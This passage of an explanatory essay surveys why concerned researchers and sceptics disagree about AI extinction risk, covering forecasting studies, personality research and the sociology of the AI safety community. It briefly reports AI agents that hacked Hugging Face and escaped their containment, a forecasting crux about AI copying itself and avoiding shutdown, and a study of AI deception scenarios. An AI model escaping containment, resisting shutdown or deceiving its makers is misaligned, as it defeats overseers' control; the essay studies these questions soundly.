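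The study recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited eleven concerned participants, who were safety researchers or generalists with a good knowledge of AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and others in effective altruism recommended the concerned participants. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on the case for concern and questioned experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarize each other's views.

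All of them estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The team defined this as either human extinction or a collapse, lasting at least a million years, to fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy. This is much narrower than AI takeover, because it wouldn't include a case where AI systems took control of the world but left several billion people alive in reasonable comfort.

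The concerned participants' median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned median was therefore 250 times the sceptical one at first and about 170 times afterwards. Little of even this small change came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the six gave a reason that sounds like an opponent's point, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose.

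Such stubbornness also appears outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% said that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% found it too complicated for a simple answer. FRI also chose its participants because they disagreed strongly, so they may have been harder to persuade than most people.

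Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that a failure to engage with or understand each other doesn't explain the groups' disagreement. They call their evidence for this "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion, and "moderate" seems right. In a final survey, each group could list the other's main arguments quite well. But the concerned participants' own list began with the argument that humanity will survive only if many things go right, and a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position omitted this argument. The sceptics seem to have learned the individual arguments without the general picture that makes them persuasive to the concerned group.

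Still, the result counts against the idea that ignorance explains most scepticism, because these sceptics had spent about two working weeks on the subject and hardly changed their minds. They were mostly professional-grade forecasters rather than AI researchers. Machine learning engineers might react differently to the same material, but nobody has yet shown that.

### What would change their minds

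Perhaps the two groups disagreed about the long-term risk only because they expected different things in the next few years. If so, they should agree about it once they imagine the same events. To test this, the participants and the team proposed about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030, and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high they would consider the long-term risk if it happened.

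The table gives each group's median answers for some of these events. "Risk" is the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the groups initially put at 25% and 0.10%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptical | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1.0% |
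| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1.0% |
| Major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| AI solves one of several famous problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
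| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 26% | 0.20% |
| The US requires tests before companies deploy AI systems | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.10% |

The groups often disagreed about what would happen, but agreeing on that would barely have narrowed the gap between their estimates of AI risk. The most useful question for narrowing it was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical pair of opponents, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.2% and a concerned participant who put it at 22.9%. If evaluators find these abilities, the concerned participant would become more worried, and the gap would grow to about 30 percentage points. If they don't, the concerned participant would become less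 worried, and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. The pair's combined forecasts give a 22% chance that evaluators find the abilities, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or a little under 22 points, which is only about 5% smaller than the original gap.

Part of the reason is mathematical. To be consistent, a person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% therefore can't expect more than a 10% chance of moving to 1% or above. A sceptic with such a low estimate may be open to evidence and still not expect to change their mind much.

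The most informative events for each group were changes of mind among people like themselves. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't move at all. One sceptic explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so a change in their views might not be a reason for the sceptic to change theirs. If the median superforecaster reached 5%, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold. The concerned group would move much less, but it would still give the superforecasters some weight, whereas the median sceptic gave the alignment researchers none.

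Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were more likely treating a change of mind as a sign of new evidence than simply following their group. If people whose judgement you trust have become more worried by 2030, something has probably happened that would worry you too. That is a sensible way to use other people's opinions, and it doesn't require social pressure. But both groups mostly trusted people who already agreed with them, so the same news could leave them further apart. For the typical pair, learning whether the alignment researchers had changed their minds would widen the disagreement by about 10% on average, more than learning the answer to any other question.

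These numbers are rough, because there were only 22 participants and most forecasts took no more than ten minutes. The team asked twice how the risk would change if there were two AI disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. When the group answered quickly, the median concerned participant said the disasters would raise the risk to 37%. When the group had about an hour, the answer was 17%, lower than their starting estimate. The second answer makes some sense, because early disasters might scare governments into acting, but the group's forecast wasn't a firm belief, since it changed direction with more thought.

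### The next thousand years

The groups were closer in their long-term expectations. Both thought "powerful AI", which outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, would very likely exist by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But they disagreed about what would happen next. The median concerned participant said AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics said it would never happen.

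The sceptics had several reasons for expecting such a long delay. Machines might master most mental work and still fail at a "long tail" of important tasks, as self-driving cars did for years. AI would need robots to control physical resources, and robots might develop more slowly than software. Society might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The sceptics gave this a 20.4% chance by 2100, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

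The team also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being because of AI. The concerned group put the chance that at least one of these would happen at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The timing was very different:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
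| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |

*Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, highlights the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. This shows that many sceptics aren't complacent, and several said they considered their own estimates worryingly high. But the sceptics' agreement with the concerned group depends on combining very different outcomes. The concerned group put the chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 at 12%, and the sceptics put it at 0.02%. People might also give a fairly high probability to almost any disaster over a thousand years.

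The difference in timing greatly affects what people should do now. If AI won't become dominant until 2450, people have four centuries to notice and correct problems, but if it becomes dominant in 2045, they have to solve most of them with roughly the institutions and knowledge they have today.

### Slow change or a smarter species

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that much of the remaining disagreement is about more than AI. Of their findings, this one bears most directly on worldviews, but it is also the least secure. It rests on patterns they saw in the participants' explanations, and they didn't test it as they tested the effect of near-term events.

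The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. In their view, new technologies take a long time to develop and spread, and people respond to dangers along the way, so it would be surprising if humanity died out within a few decades. The concerned participants tended to start from what happens to other species when a more intelligent one arrives. As humans spread across the world, large mammals on most continents went extinct.

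Both assumptions are generalizations from history, and people can find plenty of cases to support either. It is harder to decide which cases AI resembles. People's choice may depend on which of Field's two views they hold. Those who see AI as a tool may compare it with electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform the economy, while those who see it as an agent may compare it with early humans, who helped drive mammoths to extinction. Neither study tested this connection, but it would explain why arguments about off switches so quickly become arguments about history.

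The choice also determines which side has to prove its case. Both groups accepted that "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". To the sceptics, the extraordinary claim was that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. To the concerned group, it was that humans would go on living safely alongside something much smarter than themselves.

One participant, whom the team calls Teshi, described how this affects the calculations. Sceptics multiply the probabilities of the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people multiply the probabilities of the things that would have to go right for it to survive. Suppose that each list has four independent items, each with a probability of 50%. The sceptic gets a 6% chance of extinction (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), and the concerned person gets a 6% chance of survival.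 The only difference is what each assumes will happen by default. Real items wouldn't be independent. A government that ignores the first warning is more likely to ignore the next, so a long run of failures is more probable than simple multiplication suggests, and so is a long run of successes.

The concerned participants were also more willing than the sceptics to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics wanted to see real examples of dangerous behaviour, and one remarked that "reality usually overwhelms theory".

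In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader argued that this difference may not reflect how the two groups think in general. Nobody has built an AI smarter than humans or a technology that could kill everyone, so a sceptic can point to the historical record. Anyone who predicts a break with that record has to explain why the future will be different, which usually takes several steps. On this view, concerned people use such arguments because of the position they are defending, not because they are especially drawn to theory.

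Another commenter accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned side much. In their view, long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever reason people have for making them. If such an argument fails to persuade a group of smart people with good forecasting records, the commenter took that as a strong sign it isn't good enough.

The first commenter is probably right about why concerned people argue as they do, and the second is right that this doesn't make their arguments more reliable. But the superforecasters' records are weaker evidence here than they may seem. In the long-running forecasting project that Rosenberg and colleagues cite, the average question was open for 214 days. Little usually changes over such a short period, so a forecaster can do very well by assuming things will continue as they are. That skill may not carry over to predicting whether this century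 will be unlike all earlier centuries.

Someone could test whether trust in long arguments is part of a worldview by asking the same people about other subjects. If concerned researchers also find multi-step arguments persuasive in economics or foreign policy, their trust is a general habit of thought. If they trust such arguments only about AI, another commenter warned, they may be making an unjustified exception for an idea they are attached to. Rosenberg and colleagues proposed this kind of research. They also wondered about personality, because the sceptics seemed more conscientious and some readers suspected that the concerned group was more open to experience. They did not measure either trait.

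### How the forecasts have turned out

AI has since provided a small test of the assumption that things change slowly. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers, and FRI compared them with the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more:

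| What AI achieved | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of the four results about two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. The results all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they aren't independent. If they were, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts had a better idea of how fast AI was moving. The true figure is probably much closer to the ratio for a single question.

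Outside AI, expecting slow change worked better. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. The individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend, the method that Field's respondent had dismissed as unscientific.

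The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risks, so the results don't show that either concerned people or sceptics are better forecasters. The results weaken one argument for scepticism, that dangerous AI is far away because progress is slow. They provide much less evidence about whether such an AI would try to harm people or could succeed. The sceptics in the 2023 study already expected powerful AI this century, and many of their reasons for doubting extinction, such as the difficulty of killing everyone, don't depend on when it arrives.

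The cruxes from the 2023 study run until 2030, and settling them may not bring the groups much closer. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving at least one of the famous mathematics problems, compared with the concerned group's 10%. Neither group expected such a success to change their views much. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate of AI risk to 20%, and the median sceptic would raise theirs to 0.12%.

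The question about copying, resources and shutdown matters most and may be the hardest to settle. The agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got out of the environments meant to contain them, but the crux also requires evaluators to conclude that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down in the wild. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong found the wording unclear and thought that one version of the test would take a human team of engineers to pass. Rosenberg and colleagues also point out that a participant who expects AI to be dangerous may imagine a system that resists a powerful government, while one who doesn't may imagine a system that meets the criteria only on a technicality. LeCun responded to the Hugging Face attack by saying that the agents were doing what people had asked them to do, which suggests that the two sides could read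 the same evaluation in 2030 and still disagree about whether it had answered the question.

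## Personality: what trait studies have found

Rosenberg and colleagues couldn't say why some people trust theoretical arguments with many steps while others trust the historical record. They named personality as one possible reason, alongside professional training and social incentives.

Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits, known as the Big Five: openness (curiosity about ideas, art and new experiences), conscientiousness (being organised and self-disciplined), extraversion (being sociable and enthusiastic), agreeableness (being warm and cooperative) and neuroticism (easily feeling anxious or upset). Adults' scores change little over the years, so traits could in principle explain a disagreement that persisted through two months of debate.

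A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, ramekin, has proposed a detailed version of this explanation. Ramekin argues that there is little concrete evidence about the year 2100, so people's estimates depend on their general sense of how common strange and terrible things are. Neurotic people would tend to assume that the world is dangerous, and open people would be more willing to take odd ideas seriously, including the idea that the end is near. Concerned people should therefore score higher than sceptics on both neuroticism and openness.

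No published study seems to have given concerned and sceptical AI researchers the same personality questionnaire. The existing studies cover alignment researchers (with no sceptics for comparison), effective altruists who mostly don't work on AI, a few forecasters, and the public.

### Alignment researchers and effective altruists

In 2024 AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research programme, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists who didn't work on alignment. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on two online forums and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. The alignment researchers included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Most were under 30, and men outnumbered women by almost nine to one.

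The effective altruists and the alignment researchers both scored higher than the general population on extraversion, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. The effective altruists were also more agreeable than average, while the alignment researchers were about average. The effective altruists were more conscientious and agreeable than the alignment researchers, who were slightly more open, though the difference in openness could be due to chance.

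AE Studio also measured moral foundations, the basic concerns that are supposed to underlie people's moral judgements. Alignment researchers and effective altruists both scored low on traditionalism and high on compassion, and their liberty scores were spread around the middle. The effective altruists scored higher than the alignment researchers on compassion and lower on liberty.

The company then used a random forest, an algorithm that combines many simple decision trees, to predict the alignment researchers' opinions from their scores, and it did better than chance. More than 60% of the researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and the liberty score was the most useful for predicting who did.

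That makes sense, since a pause would restrict what people are allowed to do. But the result concerns views on a policy, and two researchers who fear AI equally could disagree about whether governments should be able to stop its development. Some score also has to rank first, and with only 125 people the order could easily change in another sample. For a question about how promising it is to control AI, the most useful score was the researcher's own self-control, which looks more like a coincidence of wording than a real psychological link.

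The much larger Effective Altruism Survey of 2018 had an optional section in which 1,602 people answered at least some personality questions, including two for each of the Big Five traits. Men who responded scored lower on neuroticism than other men of their age. For men in their twenties the difference was about 0.39 standard deviations, so the average man in this group was calmer than roughly 65% of his peers. Younger men and older women in the survey were also somewhat more conscientious than the general population.

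So one survey found effective altruists more neurotic than other people, and the other found the men among them less neurotic. The surveys differed in several ways:

| | AE Studio | Effective Altruism Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2018 |
| Effective altruists | About 250, active at least five hours a week | About 1,500 for each trait |
| Comparison group | Apparently only people in Brazil | People of the same age and sex |
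| Neuroticism | Higher than the comparison group | Lower among men |

The comparison group probably matters a lot. Neuroticism varies with age and sex, and effective altruists are younger and more often male than the general population, so a comparison that ignores this can make a demographic difference look like a difference in temperament. Using a Brazilian sample adds national differences. But the comparison group can't be the whole explanation, because effective altruists' own scores were also lower in 2018 than in AE Studio's survey. The two surveys used different questionnaires, which may account for some of this gap. A difference in commitment is a less likely explanation, because people who volunteered more than five hours a week in 2018 also scored lower than AE Studio's respondents.

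The 2018 result deserves more weight because it comes from a larger sample and a fairer comparison. But two questions measure a trait only roughly, and most respondents were not AI researchers.

The 2018 survey also asked which causes effective altruists should prioritise. The survey team subtracted each person's average rating of near-term causes (global poverty and mental health) from their average rating of long-term causes (AI and other existential risks). After adjustment for age and sex, none of the Big Five traits was clearly linked to the result. Giving long-term causes higher priority was weakly linked to being less inclined to imagine how others see things, having less empathic concern, and spending less time weighing alternatives before deciding.

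A student's reanalysis of nearly 1,200 of the responses happened to test ramekin's idea about openness more directly. The student predicted that people who called AI safety the top priority would be more open than people who would give it no resources, but the data didn't support this prediction. These two groups made up a small part of the sample, so the analysis could have missed a modest difference.

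### Punctual sceptics

Rosenberg and colleagues had the impression that the sceptics were the more conscientious group in the adversarial collaboration, because the sceptics spent more time on each question, were more likely to meet deadlines and kept in closer touch by email. The team did not test this impression.

This may have little to do with participants' views on AI. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, who are used to long forecasting projects and might have answered emails promptly whatever they thought of AI. The concerned participants were mostly researchers with other work to do. In the larger tournament that preceded this study, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

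Some early reviewers expected the concerned group to be higher in openness, and ramekin suggests that the tournament selected for this trait among experts. Forecasting was already part of superforecasters' lives, but spending months debating existential risk with strangers was an odd choice for an expert. The experts who accepted may have been unusually open to odd choices and beliefs. If so, the gap between experts and superforecasters partly reflects which experts took part. Nobody has tested this either.

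### What the public studies measure

Among the US public, anxious people seem to take a gloomier view of AI. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a June 2023 survey of 402 adults by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano. Before the survey, a randomly chosen group was asked to talk to a chatbot for at least ten minutes. People who scored higher on neuroticism or loneliness had less favourable views of AI's large-scale effects, while people who were more agreeable, socially confident or familiar with technology had more favourable views. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world".

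That wording makes the result hard to apply to estimates of risk. Guingrich and Graziano's paper, *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, defines P(doom) as the probability that AI will take over the world, but the statement is about worry. Someone who worries easily may agree with it while thinking a takeover very unlikely. The personality test they used also includes the description "anxious, easily upset", so some of the link may come from asking about worry twice.

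Another study, of 325 people, came closer to an actual threat model by asking participants to rate the plausibility and estimate the probability of AI deception scenarios based on Bostrom's treacherous turn. The researchers compared these answers with the Dark Triad traits of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Among participants who said they knew something about machine learning, these traits were associated with how they judged the risk. Machiavellianism and psychopathy also predicted views about the risks of ordinary, narrow AI, even after the researchers controlled for the Big Five.

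The link between being manipulative and expecting manipulative machines may not hold among experts, because saying that you know some machine learning is very different from having worked in the field for ten years. Most members of the public have thought little about whether an AI could deceive its makers, so they may fall back on their general impression of how others behave. An expert has usually heard the arguments, read the objections and watched many systems succeed and fail. Temperament could still affect how experts weigh what they know, but a study of people without that knowledge can't show how much.

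Even among non-experts, the results for neuroticism conflict. *Attitudes towards AI* explains that psychologists expected neurotic people to be more negative because they are generally more anxious and, in earlier research, found a humanlike robot eerier than other people did. *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence* reports the expected pattern. But in *The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality*, a study of 253 students in China, those who scored higher on neuroticism had fewer negative attitudes to AI (a correlation of -0.26). In the same group, openness correlated with both more positive attitudes (0.37) and more negative ones (0.25), perhaps because open people had more opinions about AI.

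The pattern changes again when researchers ask about danger. In *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, extraverted women were less likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity, whereas earlier research had found introverts more positive about AI. If a trait's effect can change direction between groups of students or between questionnaires, we cannot safely guess its effect on researchers at an AI company.

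### How much one trait could explain

If a future study found a correlation of 0.2 between researchers' neuroticism and their estimates of AI risk, neuroticism would account for only 4% of the variation in those estimates (0.2 squared is 0.04).

The effect on a typical estimate would also be small. With a correlation of 0.2, a person two standard deviations more neurotic than another would on average be only 0.4 standard deviations more concerned. The starting medians in the adversarial collaboration were 0.1% and 25%, which correspond to odds that differ by a factor of about 330. If the groups' beliefs are two standard deviations apart, on a scale where each tenfold increase in the odds is an equal step, then a difference of 0.4 standard deviations multiplies the odds by about three. That would move a sceptic from 0.1% to 0.3%, still far below 25%.

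Several traits together could explain more of the variation than any one alone. Five unrelated traits, each with a correlation of 0.2, would account for 20%. Short questionnaires are also noisy, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. If half the variation in neuroticism scores were noise, a measured correlation of 0.2 would correspond to a true one of about 0.28, which would account for 8% of the variation rather than 4%. Personality could therefore matter more than any single result suggests, but it would still leave most of the gap unexplained.

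A narrow range of traits within a profession can also hide effects. Effective altruists scored so high on "need for cognition", or enjoyment of hard thinking, that the highest possible answer was the most common one for each question. If nearly everyone in a group loves abstract problems, that trait can't explain much of the group's disagreement about AI risk, even if it drew them all there. For example, suppose that openness has a correlation of 0.4 with concern about AI in the general population, and that AI researchers vary only half as much in openness. Among researchers, the correlation would fall to about 0.21, and the share of variation in concern that openness accounts for would fall from 16% to less than 5%.

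Studies within the profession will understate how much personality explains the difference between AI researchers' views and the public's. The smaller correlation in those studies is still the right one for explaining why researchers disagree with each other, because a trait they nearly all share can't account for much of their disagreement.

### Are concerned researchers just anxious?

Existing data give little support to the popular claim that concerned researchers are simply anxious people. AE Studio did find that alignment researchers were unusually neurotic, but relative to a doubtful comparison group. If the claim were right, more neurotic effective altruists should also give higher priority to AI and other existential risks, but there was no clear sign of that in 2018. The leaders of alignment organisations, who have built their careers on the danger, should be gloomy, but in AE Studio's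 survey they were strikingly optimistic by temperament, agreeing with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is an optimist". Perhaps only optimists start organisations, but even then, an optimist can take the danger very seriously.

Anxious people should also expect bad outcomes of many kinds, and the forecasts partly support the claim. The concerned group thought a long war between major powers by 2030 was much more likely than the sceptics did. In the earlier tournament, experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to every potential cause of extinction, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. But the difference was much larger for AI than for the other causes, which a general sense of danger doesn't explain.

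The concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration were also more optimistic than the sceptics about economic growth. Their median estimate was a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, compared with the sceptics' 2%, and the groups' ranges didn't overlap. The sceptics thought it slightly more likely that people's misuse of AI would cause a large fall in human well-being by 2100 (4%, compared with 2% in the concerned group). This combination looks more like the forecasts of people who expect AI to change the world drastically, for better or worse, than those of people who merely fear the worst. That expectation might come from openness to unusual ideas, or from a belief about how capable AI will become.

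Individual stories can support either side. A user of the forum LessWrong asked people who think about AI risk to describe their concern and their temperament, guessing that anxious people would be the most concerned. The user was prone to anxiety and highly concerned, but a former professional poker player with very low neuroticism was about as worried as Paul Christiano. Only four people answered, including the user.

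A matching claim about sceptics is that they can't bear to think about bad outcomes. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) examines aversion to pessimism about AI. The researchers expected people who dislike risk to be less averse to pessimism, but found the two traits largely independent. So a person who avoids gloomy thoughts about AI isn't necessarily a risk-taker. It is unknown whether sceptical AI researchers have more of this aversion than concerned ones, and the claim that they do currently has no better support than the claim about anxiety.

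### The missing study

Finding out how much personality affects beliefs about AI risk would require measuring the same AI experts' traits, exposure to the arguments and risk estimates repeatedly over several years. No existing study does all of this. Field measured experts' opinions and their knowledge of safety concepts, but not their personalities. AE Studio measured personality but left out sceptical researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues tracked the estimates of people on both sides of the AI risk debate for two months, but did not measure their traits.

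A study needs about 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. If Rosenberg and colleagues had given their 22 participants a personality test, they would probably have missed a correlation of that size.

Ideally the study would start with students who haven't yet chosen a field, to show whether neuroticism came before or after concern about AI. The researchers should ask "How likely is this?" separately from "How much does this worry you?", and ask about pandemics and wars as well as AI, so that they could distinguish a fear of AI from a general tendency to worry. They would also have to track who drops out, because people who keep answering questionnaires year after year are likely to be more conscientious.

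## Community: who joins, what they learn and whom they trust

If personality leaves most of the disagreement among researchers unexplained, the communities they train and work in may explain more of it. Even people with quite different temperaments can come to agree after years of working together, and training in different fields can divide people with similar ones. Sociologists have studied such effects in other sciences since the 1970s, and three of their ideas are useful for thinking about AI.

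### Three ideas from the sociology of science

David Bloor argued in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976) that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes. Historians often blamed scientific errors on prejudice or ambition but treated correct beliefs as the product of the facts alone. One of Bloor's examples was N-rays, a kind of radiation that the French physicist René Blondlot announced in 1903. Blondlot detected the rays by watching for a faint light to brighten slightly in a dark room, and other French scientists saw it too. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the experiment needed, but Blondlot's team went on reporting the same readings. Expectation helps explain why Blondlot saw the rays, but Wood also arrived with expectations, and other physicists had to decide which man to trust.

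Under Bloor's rule, anyone who attributes Yampolskiy's 99.9% estimate to the influence of people around him should look for the same kind of explanation for LeCun's lack of worry. The rule doesn't imply that the two beliefs are equally well supported.

Karin Knorr Cetina compared how two sciences work in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), using the term for the practices by which people in a field come to know things. Particle physicists at the European laboratory CERN worked in very large teams. They couldn't see particles directly, so they spent much of their time studying their own detector, including its noise and its limits. Molecular biologists worked at the bench in small groups. When a procedure failed, they usually varied it until something worked, without first finding out why. Both sciences are successful, but a researcher trained in one would find some habits of the other strange.

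Donald MacKenzie studied the history of nuclear missile guidance in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The engineers who built the guidance systems had doubts about the missiles' accuracy, because they knew which assumptions the figures depended on. So did outsiders who opposed the missiles or preferred bombers. The most confident people were at a middle distance, committed to the missiles and reliant on them but not involved in producing the figures. MacKenzie called this the "certainty trough", because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology dips in the middle. He sketched the graph from what interviews and documents suggested, not from measurements.

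MacKenzie's idea is harder to apply to AI, because people can be overconfident about different things. A product manager at an AI company may be too sure that engineers can control the models, while a student who runs an AI safety club may be too sure that the models will soon surpass humans. Both rely on claims by people who train the models, so both are at his middle distance. In Field's survey, academics trusted the off switch slightly more than industry researchers did, which fits the pattern, but the difference could be due to chance.

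### The AI safety community

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher on technology and society, and four colleagues argued in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) that several overlapping communities have merged into one epistemic community around AI safety, with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. These communities grew up around effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions.

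In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said her team started with the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, which closed when his exchange went bankrupt in 2022. They then looked at the disciplines, books and institutions of the people involved, and Ahmed also interviewed people in the field. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for safety researchers, describes the team's study as an ethnography, meaning research based on observing what a group does. The team examined four sites where the community recruits people and produces knowledge.

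Ahmed and colleagues first describe online community-building, by which they mean forums and career advice. Newcomers had mostly studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics or philosophy, and had read the same few blogs and books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The career organisation 80,000 Hours taught them to rank the world's problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, and its job board listed openings at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their paper begins with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the books, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings on the forums. She would get her reading list, her career plan and many of her friends from the same people.

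Members of the community also make numerical forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Ahmed told Overthink that they have set up their own polling organisations, whose results reach journalists and officials. A reader who sees only the number can't tell how much thought went into it.

In research, authors often post their work on forums without peer review, and others build on it almost at once. This saves months, but the first people to check an argument are usually those who already accept its assumptions.

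Prize competitions can attract talented outsiders, but the funder chooses the question, so entrants work on problems that insiders consider important. Prizes can also reward dissent. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its own estimates about AI.

Ahmed and colleagues show that these institutions exist and share many people and ideas, and that members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations. They infer that the practices sustain the beliefs. That is plausible, but they didn't measure anyone's beliefs before and after joining, so they can't separate what the community teaches from what its members already thought. They also started from one donor's grants, which made close connections likely because people who share a funder often know each other.

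Ahmed and her co-authors deliberately left out other communities, including AI ethics, whose researchers concentrate on present harms such as biased hiring software. Without that comparison, we can't tell which of the features they describe are peculiar to AI safety. Ethics researchers also have favourite books, conferences and funders, and by Bloor's rule a sociologist should ask how those shape the belief that extinction risk is a distraction. Ahmed is not neutral here. She told Overthink that institutions had fallen for "hype" about AI safety, though she also described most of the people she had interviewed as very earnest.

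*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* interprets the study as a warning about "epistemic monoculture", where everyone reasons the same way and so misses the same errors. Safety experts' views were less uniform in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), for which an interviewer asked 17 of them how human-level AI would arrive, what might go wrong and what the field should do. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what people want. But more opposed such standard views than the interviewer expected, and the group was split on many important questions. The sample is too small to establish how common each view is, but it shows that the field tolerates open disagreement about its central threat model.

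### Inherited ideas

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, think that the community's history matters more than its institutions. They coined the term "TESCREAL". According to *TESCREAL*, by Gebru's institute DAIR, it stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to improve human beings through technology, and extropians were early, very optimistic transhumanists. Singularitarians expect superhuman machine intelligence to transform the world, and cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through space.

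In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that much of the motivation for building AGI comes from a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace the values of these ideologies to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century and argue that its racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes persist in them. They also argue that the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the people responsible avoid accountability. They want researchers to stop pursuing AGI and instead build systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety tests.

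The account does help explain why people who want to build AGI and people who fear it agree on so much. Both tend to think that machines far more intelligent than humans are possible and that the whole future depends on them. In the UCL survey, researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely both to fear catastrophe and to want fast development. A shared intellectual background could produce that combination, but so could a shared reading of the evidence.

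But people who inherit ideas from the same source can draw opposite conclusions from them. Globaia, which published a simplified summary of the paper, adds that not everyone associated with the ideologies holds all the views, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies. Some of the best-known rationalists want to halt the development of superintelligence, while others with the same background run companies that are trying to build it. According to Ahmed's interview with Overthink, Gebru would answer that the first group also spreads hype, since demanding a halt implies that the systems are extremely powerful. She may be right about the effect on the public. But as an explanation of belief, her argument fits any view of AGI that someone associated with the ideologies might express, so it can't be used to predict whether a particular researcher will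 want to build AGI or ban it.

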